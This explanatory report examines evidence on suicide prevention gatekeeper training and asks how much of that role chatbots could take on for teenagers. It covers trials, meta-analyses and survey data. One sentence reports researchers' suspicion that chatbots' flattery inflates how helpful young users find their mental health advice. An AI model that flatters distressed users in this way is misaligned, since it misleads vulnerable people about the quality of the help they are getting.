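# Should conversational AI act as a suicide prevention gatekeeper for young users?

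## What a suicide prevention gatekeeper does, and why chatbots now meet the same situations

A suicide prevention gatekeeper is a person without a clinical role, such as a teacher, coach or classmate, who has learned to recognise when someone may be suicidal, ask about it and refer them to help. Schools, armies and employers have trained gatekeepers for decades, because the people around a young person may notice trouble before a clinician does. Teenagers now also describe suicidal thoughts to chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some families have already gone to court after a death. Companies, parents and lawmakers therefore have to decide which parts of the gatekeeper's role a chatbot should take on.

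*Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention* (Burnette, Ramchand and Ayer, 2015), a review for the US Department of Defense, starts from the official US definition of gatekeepers as people who meet many members of their community face to face as part of their usual routine, and who can learn to identify those at risk and direct them to treatment or support. In schools, these are teachers, other staff and sometimes students. In the military, they are noncommissioned officers and chaplains. Some programs extend the term to primary care and emergency department staff. All of them qualify because of their position more than their expertise. Read literally, "face to face" excludes chatbots, but a popular chatbot plainly has regular contact with very large numbers of people.

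### The four tasks

QPR, short for Question, Persuade, Refer, is the gatekeeper course that researchers have tested most often in schools. Paul Quinnett created it in 1995, and the standard version takes about 90 minutes. The gatekeeper first has to recognise that someone may be at risk, a step the name leaves out, and then ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it.

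Recognising means noticing a warning sign, which *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program* (Quinnett, 2023) describes as the earliest detectable sign that risk has risen for the coming minutes, hours or days. The gatekeeper then asks directly whether the person is thinking about suicide. Persuading means listening without judgement and offering some hope so that the person agrees to accept help. To refer the person, the gatekeeper can simply name a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, which anyone can call or text. The gatekeeper can also make a direct handoff by connecting the person to the next helper and staying until that helper answers.

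The gatekeeper's role is deliberately limited. Quinnett stresses that QPR does not replace clinical care, and that a referral works only if a competent professional can see the person soon. He argues that in many places no such professional is available. He has an interest in this argument, since he makes it while introducing a longer course from his own institute, but any gatekeeper does depend on clinical services.

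Burnette and her co-authors also explain how gatekeeper training is supposed to save lives. It should increase gatekeepers' knowledge about suicide, their belief that people can prevent it, and their confidence in their own ability to step in, and it should reduce their reluctance to do so. Gatekeepers should then ask about suicide and refer people to help more often, which should reduce attempts and deaths. Their surroundings also matter, since an employer may support them or assign them competing duties. Whether a chatbot asks about suicide depends on how its developer trained and instructed it, so a gatekeeper's reluctance has no obvious counterpart in software.

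### Ideation, attempts and deaths

"Suicide risk" can refer to suicidal ideation, a suicide attempt or death by suicide, which differ greatly in frequency. Suicidal ideation is thinking about ending one's life, from passing thoughts to a plan. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal act carried out with some intent to die. The US health agency SAMHSA (2026) publishes yearly estimates of ideation and attempts, based on adolescents' own answers to a national survey. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) compiles official data on deaths.

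| Outcome in one year, United States | Adolescents | Per 100,000 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious thoughts of suicide (ages 12–17, 2025) | 2.6 million | 10,300 | SAMHSA |
| Suicide plan (ages 12–17, 2025) | 1.3 million | 5,100 | SAMHSA |
| Suicide attempt (ages 12–17, 2025) | 738,000 | 2,900 | SAMHSA |
| Death by suicide (ages 10–19, 2024) | 2,593 | about 6 | American Association of Suicidology |

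The ratios are rough because the age bands do not match exactly. In a school of 1,000 students with average rates, about 100 would seriously consider suicide in a given year and about 29 would attempt it, while one would die by suicide about every 16 years. The death rate is much higher in the later teens, at 9.4 per 100,000 for ages 15 to 19 compared with 2.3 for ages 10 to 14.

The survey figures are less certain than the death counts. ICT&health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support* cites data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which more than 20% of high school students had seriously considered suicide and nearly one in ten had attempted it. That is about double SAMHSA's rate for ideation and triple its rate for attempts. High school students are somewhat older than SAMHSA's group, and answers to these questions vary with wording and setting. Within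 SAMHSA's own series, however, ideation, plans and attempts among 12- to 17-year-olds all declined between 2021 and 2025.

The three outcomes also affect different groups. Across all ages, the American Association of Suicidology estimates that there are three female suicide attempts for every male attempt. But *Children and young people who die by suicide* (Rodway, Tham and colleagues, 2020) found that 71% of the 595 people aged 10 to 19 who died by suicide in the UK between 2014 and 2016 were male. A program could therefore reach most of the young people who attempt suicide and still miss many of those who die.

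### Why the role falls to people outside mental health care

In most of the national data, most young people who died by suicide had not recently been seeing a therapist, which weakens the case for investing mainly in better therapy. Rodway and her colleagues obtained records, mainly from inquests, on 544 of the UK deaths. About a quarter of these young people had been in contact with mental health services in their last three months (22% of the boys and 37% of the girls), and 40% had no known contact at any time with specialist services. Those services include social care and youth justice but not family doctors or emergency departments. *Suicide After Contact With Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services* (Astrup, Myhre and colleagues, 2022) linked Norway's death and patient registries for 2008 to 2018. Of the 316 people aged 10 to 19 who died, 23% had used child and adolescent mental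 health services in the previous year. That figure somewhat understates contact with care, because older teenagers may go to adult services instead. Among under-18s it was 35%.

US records show a similar pattern. In *Youth Suicide and Preceding Mental Health Diagnosis*, 59.6% of the 10- to 24-year-olds who died by suicide from 2010 to 2021 had no documented mental health diagnosis. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, which draws on 32 states in 2016, reports that about 30% of the 10- to 17-year-olds who died by suicide and whose circumstances were known were in mental health treatment when they died.

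Sweden is the exception. According to *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults*, 63% of the children who died had contact with psychiatric services in the preceding 24 months, and 92% had contact with some part of the health system. The two-year window explains some of the difference from Norway and the UK. Despite this high rate of contact, the medical notes recorded suicidal communication or an earlier attempt for only 29% of these children.

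Some of the young people in the UK study who never reached a specialist service had previously voiced suicidal ideas or harmed themselves, so someone outside those services may have heard about it. A minor who wants treatment usually depends on an adult to consent to it, pay for it or arrange it. The gatekeeper's job is to connect whoever hears about the risk with an adult who can act on it.

### Surveillance or communication

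Peter Wyman and his colleagues tested QPR, a gatekeeper training program, among staff of 32 schools in Cobb County, Georgia, and published the trial in 2008. They compared two explanations of how a trained adult finds out that a student is suicidal. *How Do School Staff Benefit from Gatekeeper Training in Suicide Prevention?* (Wyman, Brown and colleagues, 2023) explains the reasoning behind the trial.

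In the surveillance model, suicidal students show signs that an informed adult can recognize. Under this model, adults who know the signs and the procedure will find and refer more students, all trained adults are about equally useful, and a school should train as many as it can. Cobb County seemed to have plenty of room for improvement. It had run a suicide prevention plan since 1987, but its roughly 200 crisis referrals a year equaled only about 5% of the number of students who reported attempts.

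The communication model (called "engagement" in the slides) starts from the observation that many students do not show their distress, many visible risk factors are not specific to suicide, and even professionals recognise young people's problems poorly. On this view, an adult finds out by talking with the student, so training works mainly through adults whom students already talk to. A student survey gave the model some support, because the students at highest risk were the least inclined to approach the adults whom the school had assigned to them. Among students who had attempted suicide, 18% said they would talk to a counsellor if life overwhelmed them, compared with 38% of other students, and 22% believed that a counsellor could help, compared with 47%. The trial results also gave it some support, because the extra asking about suicide was concentrated among staff who had already been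 asking students about suicide or distress.

A chatbot resembles the adult in the communication model, because the teenager opens the conversation and chooses what to disclose, and nobody has to infer distress from behaviour. But the model calls for a *competent* adult, who responds well and can bring the student to care, and being easy to talk to doesn't guarantee either ability. A chatbot service can also include surveillance, if the company runs software that scans messages for signs of risk and acts on what it flags. Surveillance can discourage disclosure, because a teenager who confides in a chatbot to keep something from adults may stop if adults could be told.

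### How often teenagers turn to chatbots

Chatbot use is now common among US teenagers. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that 64% of the 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in a Pew survey had used one, more than one in four of them daily. More teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork than for emotional support or advice. The shares were 54% and 12% in the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on answers from September and October 2025.

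Surveys that ask broader questions find higher percentages. Education Week (2026) reports a 2025 survey by the child safety nonprofit Thorn in which 29% of 9- to 17-year-olds had asked a chatbot for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought advice or help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a mental health professional. Both surveys' questions cover everyday distress as well as crises, so neither survey measures how many teenagers discuss suicide with a chatbot.

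RAND also found that 63% of those who sought such advice had told nobody about it. Psychiatric News' *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* quotes the researchers as saying that this privacy may let young people avoid the stigma of telling someone, but also keeps trusted adults from knowing. The researchers suspect that chatbots' tendency to flatter may partly explain why 92% of users called the advice helpful.

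The detailed results in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) do not support the idea that chatbots mostly reach the young people whom clinicians miss. People who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to use a chatbot for mental health. Girls and young women had about twice the odds of doing so as boys and young men, although boys account for most suicide deaths and have the least contact with services. However, use rises steeply with age, as the suicide rate does.

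The most direct evidence on suicide comes from OpenAI's own logs. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies the first figure to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million people a week.

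OpenAI cautions that these conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them can change the estimate substantially. The figure also covers users of all ages. Adolescents report suicidal plans nearly three times as often as adults in SAMHSA's data (5.1% against 1.8%), which would raise the teenage share, but the youngest teenagers are also the least likely to bring their feelings to a chatbot. Multiplying 0.15% by the number of teenage users would therefore give only a guess. The figure also can't be compared directly with yearly survey rates, because it counts what people typed in a single week. Even if the true figure were much smaller, ChatGPT would still be in the gatekeeper's situation many thousands of times a week.

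### The same student, seen by a teacher and by a chatbot

A teacher and a chatbot may both be available to a 15-year-old who is thinking about suicide, but they have different information. The teacher can notice the student's expression, absences, slipping work and worried friends, and compare these with last term. But the teacher sees the student for only a few hours a week, among many others, and may never hear about the suicidal thoughts. The chatbot has only what the student types, says or uploads. That may include thoughts the student has told no adult, and it may arrive at two in the morning or during the school holidays. If the messages stop, the chatbot cannot tell whether the student has gone to sleep or is in danger.

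The teacher also knows who the student is and can check an impression with a colleague or a parent. A chatbot may have months of earlier conversations to draw on, if the service stores them, but may still not know the student's real name, age or location. It has only the student's own account, with nobody to confirm or correct it.

Teachers and chatbots differ most in whom they can contact. A teacher can walk a student down the hall to a counsellor. In Cobb County, each school had a counsellor with advanced training, and the district had arranged rapid evaluations with local mental health providers. OpenAI trains its models to direct people to crisis lines and other professional help, which is the lightest form of referral and leaves the student to make the call. A chatbot can contact someone else only if the company has built a way to do so, knows whom to reach and has decided when to use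 it. Some companies have begun to do this with parental alerts, which notify a linked parent when the company judges that a teenager may be in danger.

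## What gatekeeper training changes in teachers, coaches and other adults

Gatekeeper training should increase adults' knowledge and confidence, which should make them more likely to intend to step in, and then to ask young people about suicide and refer them for help. Researchers have measured each of these steps. Confidence and intention rise a lot, knowledge rises but fades, and asking and referring change much less.

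Most of the studies report effect sizes. An effect size is the difference in average score between two groups, or between two dates, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### The 2008 QPR trial in Cobb County

The Cobb County trial covered 12 high schools and 20 middle schools with about 55,000 students. Wyman and colleagues grouped the 32 schools by level and by number of crisis referrals in the previous year, so that both halves of the trial would start out similar. They then randomly chose 16 schools to receive QPR first, while the other 16 waited. This design, called a cluster-randomised trial because it assigns whole schools instead of individual people, suits a school program because a trained teacher may pass the lesson on to untrained colleagues at the same school.

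The trial began in January 2004. The researchers surveyed a random sample of 342 staff before the training and again about a year later. Of these, 60% were teachers and the rest were support staff, administrators, and health or social service staff. The final analysis included 249 of them, 122 from the early schools and 127 from the waiting schools, according to a meta-analysis of randomised trials by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), also called *Gatekeeper training for suicide prevention*. In the early schools, 76% of staff took the 90-minute course, and half of those trained also took a refresher.

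The largest gains were in how staff rated themselves. Their confidence in their ability to act as a gatekeeper rose by 1.22 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person above roughly 89% of untrained staff if the scores follow a bell curve. Their ratings of their own knowledge rose by 1.06, but their measured knowledge of warning signs and QPR steps rose by less than half as much, 0.46. Their reluctance to engage with suicidal students fell by 0.29.

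Asking and referring changed less. The number of students whom staff said they had asked about suicide in the past six months rose by 0.23, and so did a combined measure of other gatekeeper actions, such as making an immediate referral or keeping a student safe. A minority of staff who asked more students produced the whole average gain in asking. More than 75% of staff did not report asking any student about suicide in any of the surveys, and the researchers concluded that 87% did not benefit on this measure.

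That minority consisted mainly of staff who were already asking, as the communication model predicts. Knowledge and attitudes improved most among the least prepared staff, who then mostly did nothing new. The training also had no effect on how often staff asked students about distress in general, or on whether students came to them with problems. If students disclose mainly to adults they already talk to, a 90-minute course does little to increase the number of such adults.

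Job role mattered as well:

- Teachers learned more and became more confident, but only those already engaged with students asked more of them about suicide.
- Support staff improved in their attitudes, with no change in behaviour.
- Administrators did ask more students about suicide.
- Counsellors and health staff became more alert, which surprised the researchers, since these people presumably had the least to learn.

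The result most damaging to the simple chain is that changes in a staff member's knowledge or attitudes did not predict how many students that person reported referring a year later. Asking students about distress and having students come to talk did predict reported referrals. Wyman and his colleagues therefore suggested a short course for everyone and a longer one, with practice, for the adults most likely to hear from suicidal students.

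### A longer course for Chinese head teachers

A much larger trial comes closer to that second level. *Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested the Life Gatekeeper program in Yunfu, a relatively poor city in Guangdong province. The trial enrolled all 84 schools with at least 25 classes and randomly assigned half to the program and half to a waiting list.

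The program has eight sessions. Professionals trained two or three mental health teachers from each school online, and those teachers then used pre-recorded materials to teach the course to their colleagues in person. The 4,140 trainees were head teachers (2,051 in program schools and 2,089 in waiting schools). In China, a head teacher is responsible for one class, including getting to know each student, overseeing their mental health and staying in touch with other staff. Provincial rules also require schools to monitor and accompany a student at obvious risk of suicide and to inform the guardians promptly. These trainees therefore already had a duty to act and the kind of position that made a difference in Cobb County.

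The researchers surveyed participants before the course, just after it, and after 6 and 12 months. About 92% stayed to the end, which is unusually high for this field.

| Effect compared with the waiting list | Just after | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge about suicide | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Confidence in own competence | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Willingness to intervene | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
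| Stigmatising attitudes (lower is better) | −0.85 | −0.49 | −0.34 |

Each effect had shrunk by at least half after a year, with most of the loss in the first six months. Chen and colleagues suspect that newly trained teachers get too few chances to use what they learned, and recommend a booster session after six months.

Teachers' behaviour also improved, unlike in most other trials. Over the 12 months, teachers in program schools identified 2,096 students as at risk, roughly one per teacher, compared with 1,335 in waiting schools. Program teachers talked to 37% of the students they identified (22% in waiting schools), spoke with the caregivers of 37% (22%) and referred 20% to professional help (12%). The reported test statistics imply effect sizes of roughly 0.35 for talking to students and 0.24 for referring them. The referral effect is about the same as in Cobb County, and both are well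 below the program's immediate effect on knowledge.

These trained teachers did not talk to most of the students they believed to be at risk, and they referred only one in five. Some of these students may already have been getting help. But recognising risk was clearly not the only obstacle, even for teachers with eight sessions of training and official responsibility for the class.

The behaviour figures call for caution because they all come from the teachers' own reports, and the teachers knew whether they had taken the course. Training may also have changed whom a teacher counts as "at risk", so the extra 761 students could include both real cases that untrained teachers missed and students who were never suicidal. The researchers collected no data from students that could separate the two. I still consider this the best evidence that training can change what teachers do, because the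 trial was large and randomised, and follow-up was nearly complete at 12 months.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result partly to role play, in which teachers took turns as the gatekeeper, the student and an observer. Their trial can't confirm this, since no group of teachers took the same course without the role play.

### Does practising the conversation help?

In *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, Cross, Seaburn and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of adding role play to gatekeeper training. School staff and parents from an upstate New York district of about 4,200 students attended a one-hour QPR session, and a randomly assigned half then practiced for another 25 minutes. This group watched the trainers act out a wrong way and a right way to talk with a suicidal student, then rehearsed three scenarios in groups of three. The main analysis covered 91 school staff and 56 parents, and excluded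 mental health professionals because they already knew most of the material.

This trial is valuable for how it measured skill. Each participant talked for five to ten minutes with an actor playing a distressed teenager, once immediately after the training and again three months later. The actor followed a script that gave increasingly direct signs of suicide risk. Raters then scored videos of the conversations for general communication, asking directly about suicide, persuading and referring. They did not know which condition a participant was in or whether they were watching the first or second conversation.

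Practice helped somewhat. On a scale with a maximum of 15, the practice group scored 11.9 just after training and the other group scored 11.1. Three months later the scores had dropped to 11.0 and 10.5, which put the practice group about where the other group had been just after training. Most of the advantage came from better listening and clarifying questions. The difference in asking about suicide was not statistically significant, and practice made no difference to persuading or referring.

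The follow-up also shows that asking participants how confident they feel can miss a decline in skill. Scores for asking directly about suicide fell in both groups over the three months, from 2.7 to 2.2 out of 3 with practice and from 2.4 to 2.1 without. Over the same period, participants' confidence in their ability to intervene stayed level or rose slightly, although only 67 of them answered those questions because of an administrative error.

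Participants with practice reported an average of 0.76 referrals over the three months, and those without it reported 0.74. Better performance with an actor did not lead to more reported referrals, but the trial was too small to settle the matter. The uncertainty around the difference between the groups is roughly half a referral per person in either direction. Both groups had taken QPR, so the comparison cannot show whether QPR itself increases referrals. School staff reported more referrals than parents (0.94 against 0.42), although the two were about equally knowledgeable and confident. Staff meet more young people, which may account for much of the difference.

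### An hour of training online, and the evidence on coaches

Online courses can reach far more people than any of these programs. *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* (von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues, 2026) examines a free one-hour Dutch course, based on QPR, for adults who deal with people aged about 12 to 25. The suicide prevention foundation 113 launched the course in 2021. Of 15,347 eligible adults who took it during the study, 9,182 agreed to take part. Nearly nine in ten came through their work or studies, and health care workers were the largest group, followed by people in education.

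The study had no control group. Participants rated their own knowledge and confidence before the course, just after it and three months later. On a scale from 4 to 20, self-rated knowledge rose from 11.6 to 16.1 among people who took the course for work or study, and from 9.9 to 15.8 among family members, friends and others who took it for personal reasons. These gains are very large, with effect sizes of about 2. Confidence rose by 1.3 to 1.5.

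Only 913 people answered the three-month survey, about a tenth of those who had started. In this group, knowledge had fallen by about 0.7 to 0.8 since the end of the course and confidence by 0.25 to 0.4, though both remained well above their starting levels. In the preceding three months, 40% had talked with a young person who had suicidal thoughts, and 27% had helped one find help. We can't tell whether the course contributed, because nobody asked participants about their behaviour before the course. Many worked in health care and might have had those conversations anyway.

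The researchers also found that neither knowledge nor confidence at the end of the course predicted whether a participant later talked with a suicidal young person or helped one find help. This matches the Cobb County result on referrals, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears because the analysis grouped people who had met no suicidal young person with people who had met one and stayed silent. Differences in opportunity could easily hide a modest effect of knowledge.

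Two things did predict behaviour. Participants who had taken further suicide prevention training since the course had 1.8 times the odds of having had such a conversation and 1.6 times the odds of having helped someone find help. The extra training may have helped, but people already worried about a suicidal student or relative also had more reason to seek it. The second predictor was the gatekeeper's relationship to the young person. Family members, friends and others who took the course for personal reasons were more likely to have talked with a young person than those who took it for work or study, but many in the personal group probably enrolled with a particular person in mind.

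Participants' written comments give some idea of the obstacles that remain after training, none of which better knowledge of warning signs would have removed. Some participants still found it hard to ask about suicide. Others asked but met resistance, often because the young person did not want their parents to know. One gatekeeper responded by letting a student choose between telling her parents and telling a general practitioner, and she chose the doctor. Others faced long waiting lists.

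Coaches are a standard example of a gatekeeper, but these studies provide very little evidence about them. In the Dutch evaluation they belong to a mixed group of 604 people that also includes police officers, church volunteers and casino staff. The group's self-rated knowledge rose from 11.0 to 16.2 and its confidence from 11.9 to 15.6, similar to the gains in other groups. The evaluation gives no separate figures for coaches on these measures or on referrals. The participant summary in Liu and colleagues' review lists school staff, students, nurses, pastors, relatives of people with mental disorders and contacts of veterans, among others, but not coaches. The Cobb County findings make it plausible that a coach whom athletes already confide in would benefit more than a typical teacher, but this is an extrapolation from teachers and other school staff.

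### Where the pooled results put the weak link

We can compare the steps more systematically using two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *The Effects of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training on Behavioral Intention* (Spafford, McWhirter Boisen and colleagues, 2024) included 43 studies with 21,720 participants and measured how much trained adults changed over time. Liu and colleagues included only randomised trials, 16 of them, and compared trained people with a control group. The periods in the table are approximate because the first team separated short from long follow-up at six months and the second at five.

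| Step | Type of comparison | Just after | Short follow-up | Long follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Trained against control | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Confidence | Trained against control | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Intention to intervene | Before against after | 1.03 | 0.78 | not pooled |
| Intervention behaviour | Before against after | not measured | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Intervention behaviour | Trained against control | not pooled | 0.07 | 0.15 |

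The effect of training weakens most between intention and behaviour. In Spafford and colleagues' analysis, the effect on intention to intervene was still 0.78 at short follow-up, while the effect on behaviour was 0.33. The effect on behaviour is even smaller in the randomised trials. Liu and colleagues' overall estimate is 0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.37), so those trials are compatible with either no effect or a modest one.

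I don't think the randomised estimate is a fair summary either. First, both groups in the role-play trial by Cross and colleagues took QPR, but Liu and colleagues describe its control group as untrained and list the trial among those that measured behaviour. Including that comparison would pull the average towards zero. Second, their 16 trials do not include the Life Gatekeeper trial, which is far larger than the others I have described and found clear effects on behaviour. Adding it would raise the estimate. I would guess that a good program changes behaviour by about 0.2 to 0.3, at least when the trainees work closely with students.

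Other research is mostly consistent with a small effect. *Preventing adolescent suicide* (2019), a review of training for teachers and parents, found that it improved knowledge but found little evidence that it changed behaviour. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* found lasting gains in knowledge and confidence but only a slight increase in self-reported gatekeeper behaviour. *Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program* (Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder, 2022), a study of 12 German secondary schools, was more encouraging and found that trained staff had more conversations with students in need. But schools were assigned to conditions by alternation, which protects less against bias than random assignment.

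The pooled figures also suggest that knowledge fades faster than confidence. After the first few months, the knowledge effect in the randomised trials is about a third of its initial size, while the confidence effect has barely changed. The Dutch participants followed the same pattern, but the Chinese teachers lost both at about the same rate. Where confidence outlasts knowledge, staff may feel prepared but no longer remember what to do.

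One explanation for the gap between intention and behaviour is a lack of opportunity. Spafford (2023), in the dissertation behind the meta-analysis, points out that many studies follow trainees for only a few months, during which some may never meet anyone who is suicidal. This surely explains part of the gap, but it can't explain why the Chinese teachers did not talk to most of the students they had already identified.

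### Why before-and-after gains overstate the effect

Of the 43 studies in Spafford's review, 32 had no comparison group and only three were randomised. Without a comparison group, researchers can't separate the effect of training from other changes during the same period. Suppose trained teachers go from asking one student a year about suicide to asking two, while untrained teachers in similar schools go from one to 1.7. A before-and-after study would show a gain of one student, but the training would account for only 0.3. The rest might come from a new district policy, a death in the community or a survey that made everyone think about the subject.

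*Randomized Trial of Suicide Gatekeeper Training for Social Work Students* (Jacobson, Osteen and colleagues, 2012) compared students who took the training with students who were waiting for it. The trained group gained more knowledge, confidence and skill. But both groups improved on referral and other gatekeeper behaviours, and both became less reluctant to engage with suicidal clients. Without the waiting group, all of these improvements would have looked like effects of the training.

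The choice of comparison matters even in a randomised trial. The review *Suicide prevention curriculum development for health and social care students* reports that Hill and colleagues gave their control group a suicide prevention module that deliberately left out the gatekeeper skills. People who received the full training felt better prepared and more confident than the controls, but they did not know more and were no more likely to say they would use the skills. General information about suicide may therefore account for part of what gatekeeper courses achieve.

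More than half of the studies in Spafford's review also had high dropout, and people who have used the training have more reason to answer a follow-up survey than people who have not. About nine in ten people did not answer in the Dutch evaluation, so the 40% rate of reported conversations could be far from the rate among everyone trained.

The averages may also be too high if some small studies were never published. When Liu and colleagues applied a standard correction for this, the immediate effect on knowledge fell from 0.72 to 0.13, with a very wide margin of error. I wouldn't take the corrected figure literally, since the Life Gatekeeper trial alone found an effect of 1.05 in more than 4,000 teachers, but the size of the drop indicates how unstable these averages are.

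### Why self-reported referrals are weak evidence

Every study in Spafford's review relied on participants' own reports. A teacher who has just learned that good gatekeepers ask and refer has a reason to remember doing so, and may start to count a brief conversation in the corridor as a referral. A control group does not remove this bias, because only the trained group has learned which answers sound good. Teachers also forget, especially when a survey covers six or twelve months.

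Even an accurate count of referrals would not show whether the students were actually suicidal, whether they ever saw a counsellor or whether the counsellor helped. School and clinic records could at least partly answer the first two questions. Such evidence is rare, but Orygen's *Suicide prevention research bulletin* cites a study in which referral rates and later treatment of at-risk students suggested that training school staff can help young people reach care. The studies in Cobb County, Yunfu, New York and the Netherlands also did not test whether fewer young people attempted suicide. The European SEYLE trial did, and it included a QPR arm.

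### What this implies for a chatbot that passes a knowledge test

Participants in the Dutch course averaged about 9.5 correct answers on an optional ten-question test at the end, but their self-rated knowledge at that point did not predict who would later talk with a suicidal young person. Researchers now give language models comparable tests of suicide knowledge, but a model that passes has completed only the step that was easiest for humans.

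The comparison between teachers and chatbots is imperfect because a chatbot doesn't get nervous before asking about suicide or forget its training over time, although its developer may change its behaviour with an update. It also has many opportunities to use what it knows. So a model could in principle turn knowledge into action more reliably than a teacher does. But a knowledge test can't establish this, because it doesn't measure how a model responds when a teenager changes the subject, refuses to involve a parent or has nowhere to go for treatment. The filmed conversations with actors come closer to what we want to know about a model, but the people who performed better in them did not report more referrals.

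## What school and peer programs change in suicide attempts and deaths

Gatekeeper training is supposed to lead to fewer suicide attempts, and the European SEYLE trial (Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe) counted them. Danuta Wasserman and her colleagues enrolled 11,110 pupils, with a median age of 15, from 168 schools in ten countries, and published the main results in 2015. They randomly assigned each school to one of four conditions:

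- Teachers and other staff took QPR.
- Pupils took part in workshops called Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM).
- Mental health professionals screened pupils with a questionnaire and invited those who seemed at risk to an interview.
- Pupils only saw educational posters in their classrooms. These schools were the control group.

*Effectiveness of school mental health awareness interventions* (Deighton, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) describes YAM as five lessons led by an instructor from outside the school. Pupils do role play, share their own ideas about staying mentally healthy, and practise helping each other with everyday dilemmas. YAM therefore requires very little from the school's own teachers, whereas QPR relies entirely on them.

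Hill, Steeger and colleagues report in *Addressing Suicide and Mental Health Through Universal Childhood Intervention* (2025) that the groups did not differ at three months. At 12 months, 0.70% of pupils in the YAM schools had made a new suicide attempt, compared with 1.51% in the control schools (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85).

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The raw odds here are 0.0070 and 0.0153, which gives a ratio of 0.46. The published ratio is 0.45 because it comes from a statistical model that allows for similarities between pupils at the same school. Because attempts are this rare, an odds ratio of 0.45 means about 55% fewer of them.

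YAM would prevent about 8 attempts in a year among 1,000 pupils like these. The true effect could be much smaller, because the confidence interval runs from a 15% reduction to a 76% reduction. The four groups averaged about 2,800 pupils at the start, so the comparison is based on a few dozen attempts, all of them self-reported. The analysis left out pupils who had already attempted suicide or who had severe suicidal thoughts when the trial began, so it can't show whether YAM helps the pupils at highest risk.

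### Why SEYLE does not show that QPR has no effect

Neither QPR nor screening reduced suicide attempts by a statistically significant amount. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a reduction is conventionally considered significant if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 1. An interval that includes 1 can also include reductions large enough to matter, so a non-significant result often can't rule out either no effect or a meaningful reduction.

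The YAM result shows roughly how large an effect SEYLE could detect. The upper end of the YAM confidence interval (0.85) is about 1.9 times the estimated odds ratio (0.45). Another program tested with the same precision would need an estimated odds ratio below about 0.53 to reach significance, so it would have to cut attempts almost in half. If QPR truly lowered the odds of an attempt by 30%, a trial this precise would have only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

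The effect is probably smaller than that, because training only modestly changes how often staff ask and refer, and each referral still has to lead to help that works. SEYLE had little chance of detecting any resulting reduction in attempts.

SEYLE also doesn't establish that YAM works better than QPR. One program's effect can be statistically significant and the other's not, even if the true difference between them is small. Testing whether YAM works better would require a direct comparison of the YAM and QPR schools, which would be less precise than the size of the YAM effect might suggest because both groups had so few attempts.

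### A later trial of YAM in England

Deighton and her colleagues tested YAM again in England, in a trial called AWARE. They randomly assigned 153 schools, with 12,166 pupils aged 13 to 14, to YAM, to a Canadian mental health curriculum called The Guide or to their usual practice. They measured emotional difficulties with a questionnaire and did not include suicide attempts among the outcomes.

YAM made no significant difference to emotional difficulties at the first follow-up, three to six months after the lessons started. At 9 to 12 months, pupils in YAM schools reported more emotional difficulties than those in comparison schools. *Intervention that helps students normalise everyday emotions the most*, published by Anna Freud, the charity that ran the research, describes this increase as small. Deighton and colleagues still advise English secondary schools not to use YAM until researchers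 know more about how to prevent longer-term harm.

Incomplete delivery explains some of this, since 22% of the pupils analysed in the YAM group received no sessions. In schools that delivered the lessons, emotional difficulties fell at first. But incomplete delivery cannot easily explain why difficulties later rose above those in schools that never had the program. A similar rise followed The Guide, which has different content and trains the school's own teachers. The cause may therefore be something the two programs share, such as encouraging 13-year-olds to pay more attention to their feelings, or making them more willing to report distress on a questionnaire.

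AWARE and SEYLE do not directly contradict each other, because average distress could rise slightly while fewer pupils attempt suicide. This may happen, for example, if pupils become more aware of their feelings and also better at asking for help. But SEYLE found a benefit at about the same point in follow-up as AWARE found harm. A school choosing YAM today would be relying on one trial with few suicide attempts, when a larger group of English pupils ended up slightly worse on a related measure.

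### Three American trials of Sources of Strength

*Diffusion of a Peer-Led Suicide Preventive Intervention* describes how Sources of Strength works through students whom their classmates listen to. Schools recruit these "peer leaders" from different friendship groups and train them together with staff advisers. They learn about sources of support such as trusted adults, family, friends, healthy activities and medical care. The peer leaders run presentations and poster campaigns and talk with friends, with continuing guidance from the advisers. The program aims to make asking for help normal and to connect students with adults, especially students who have no adult to turn to.

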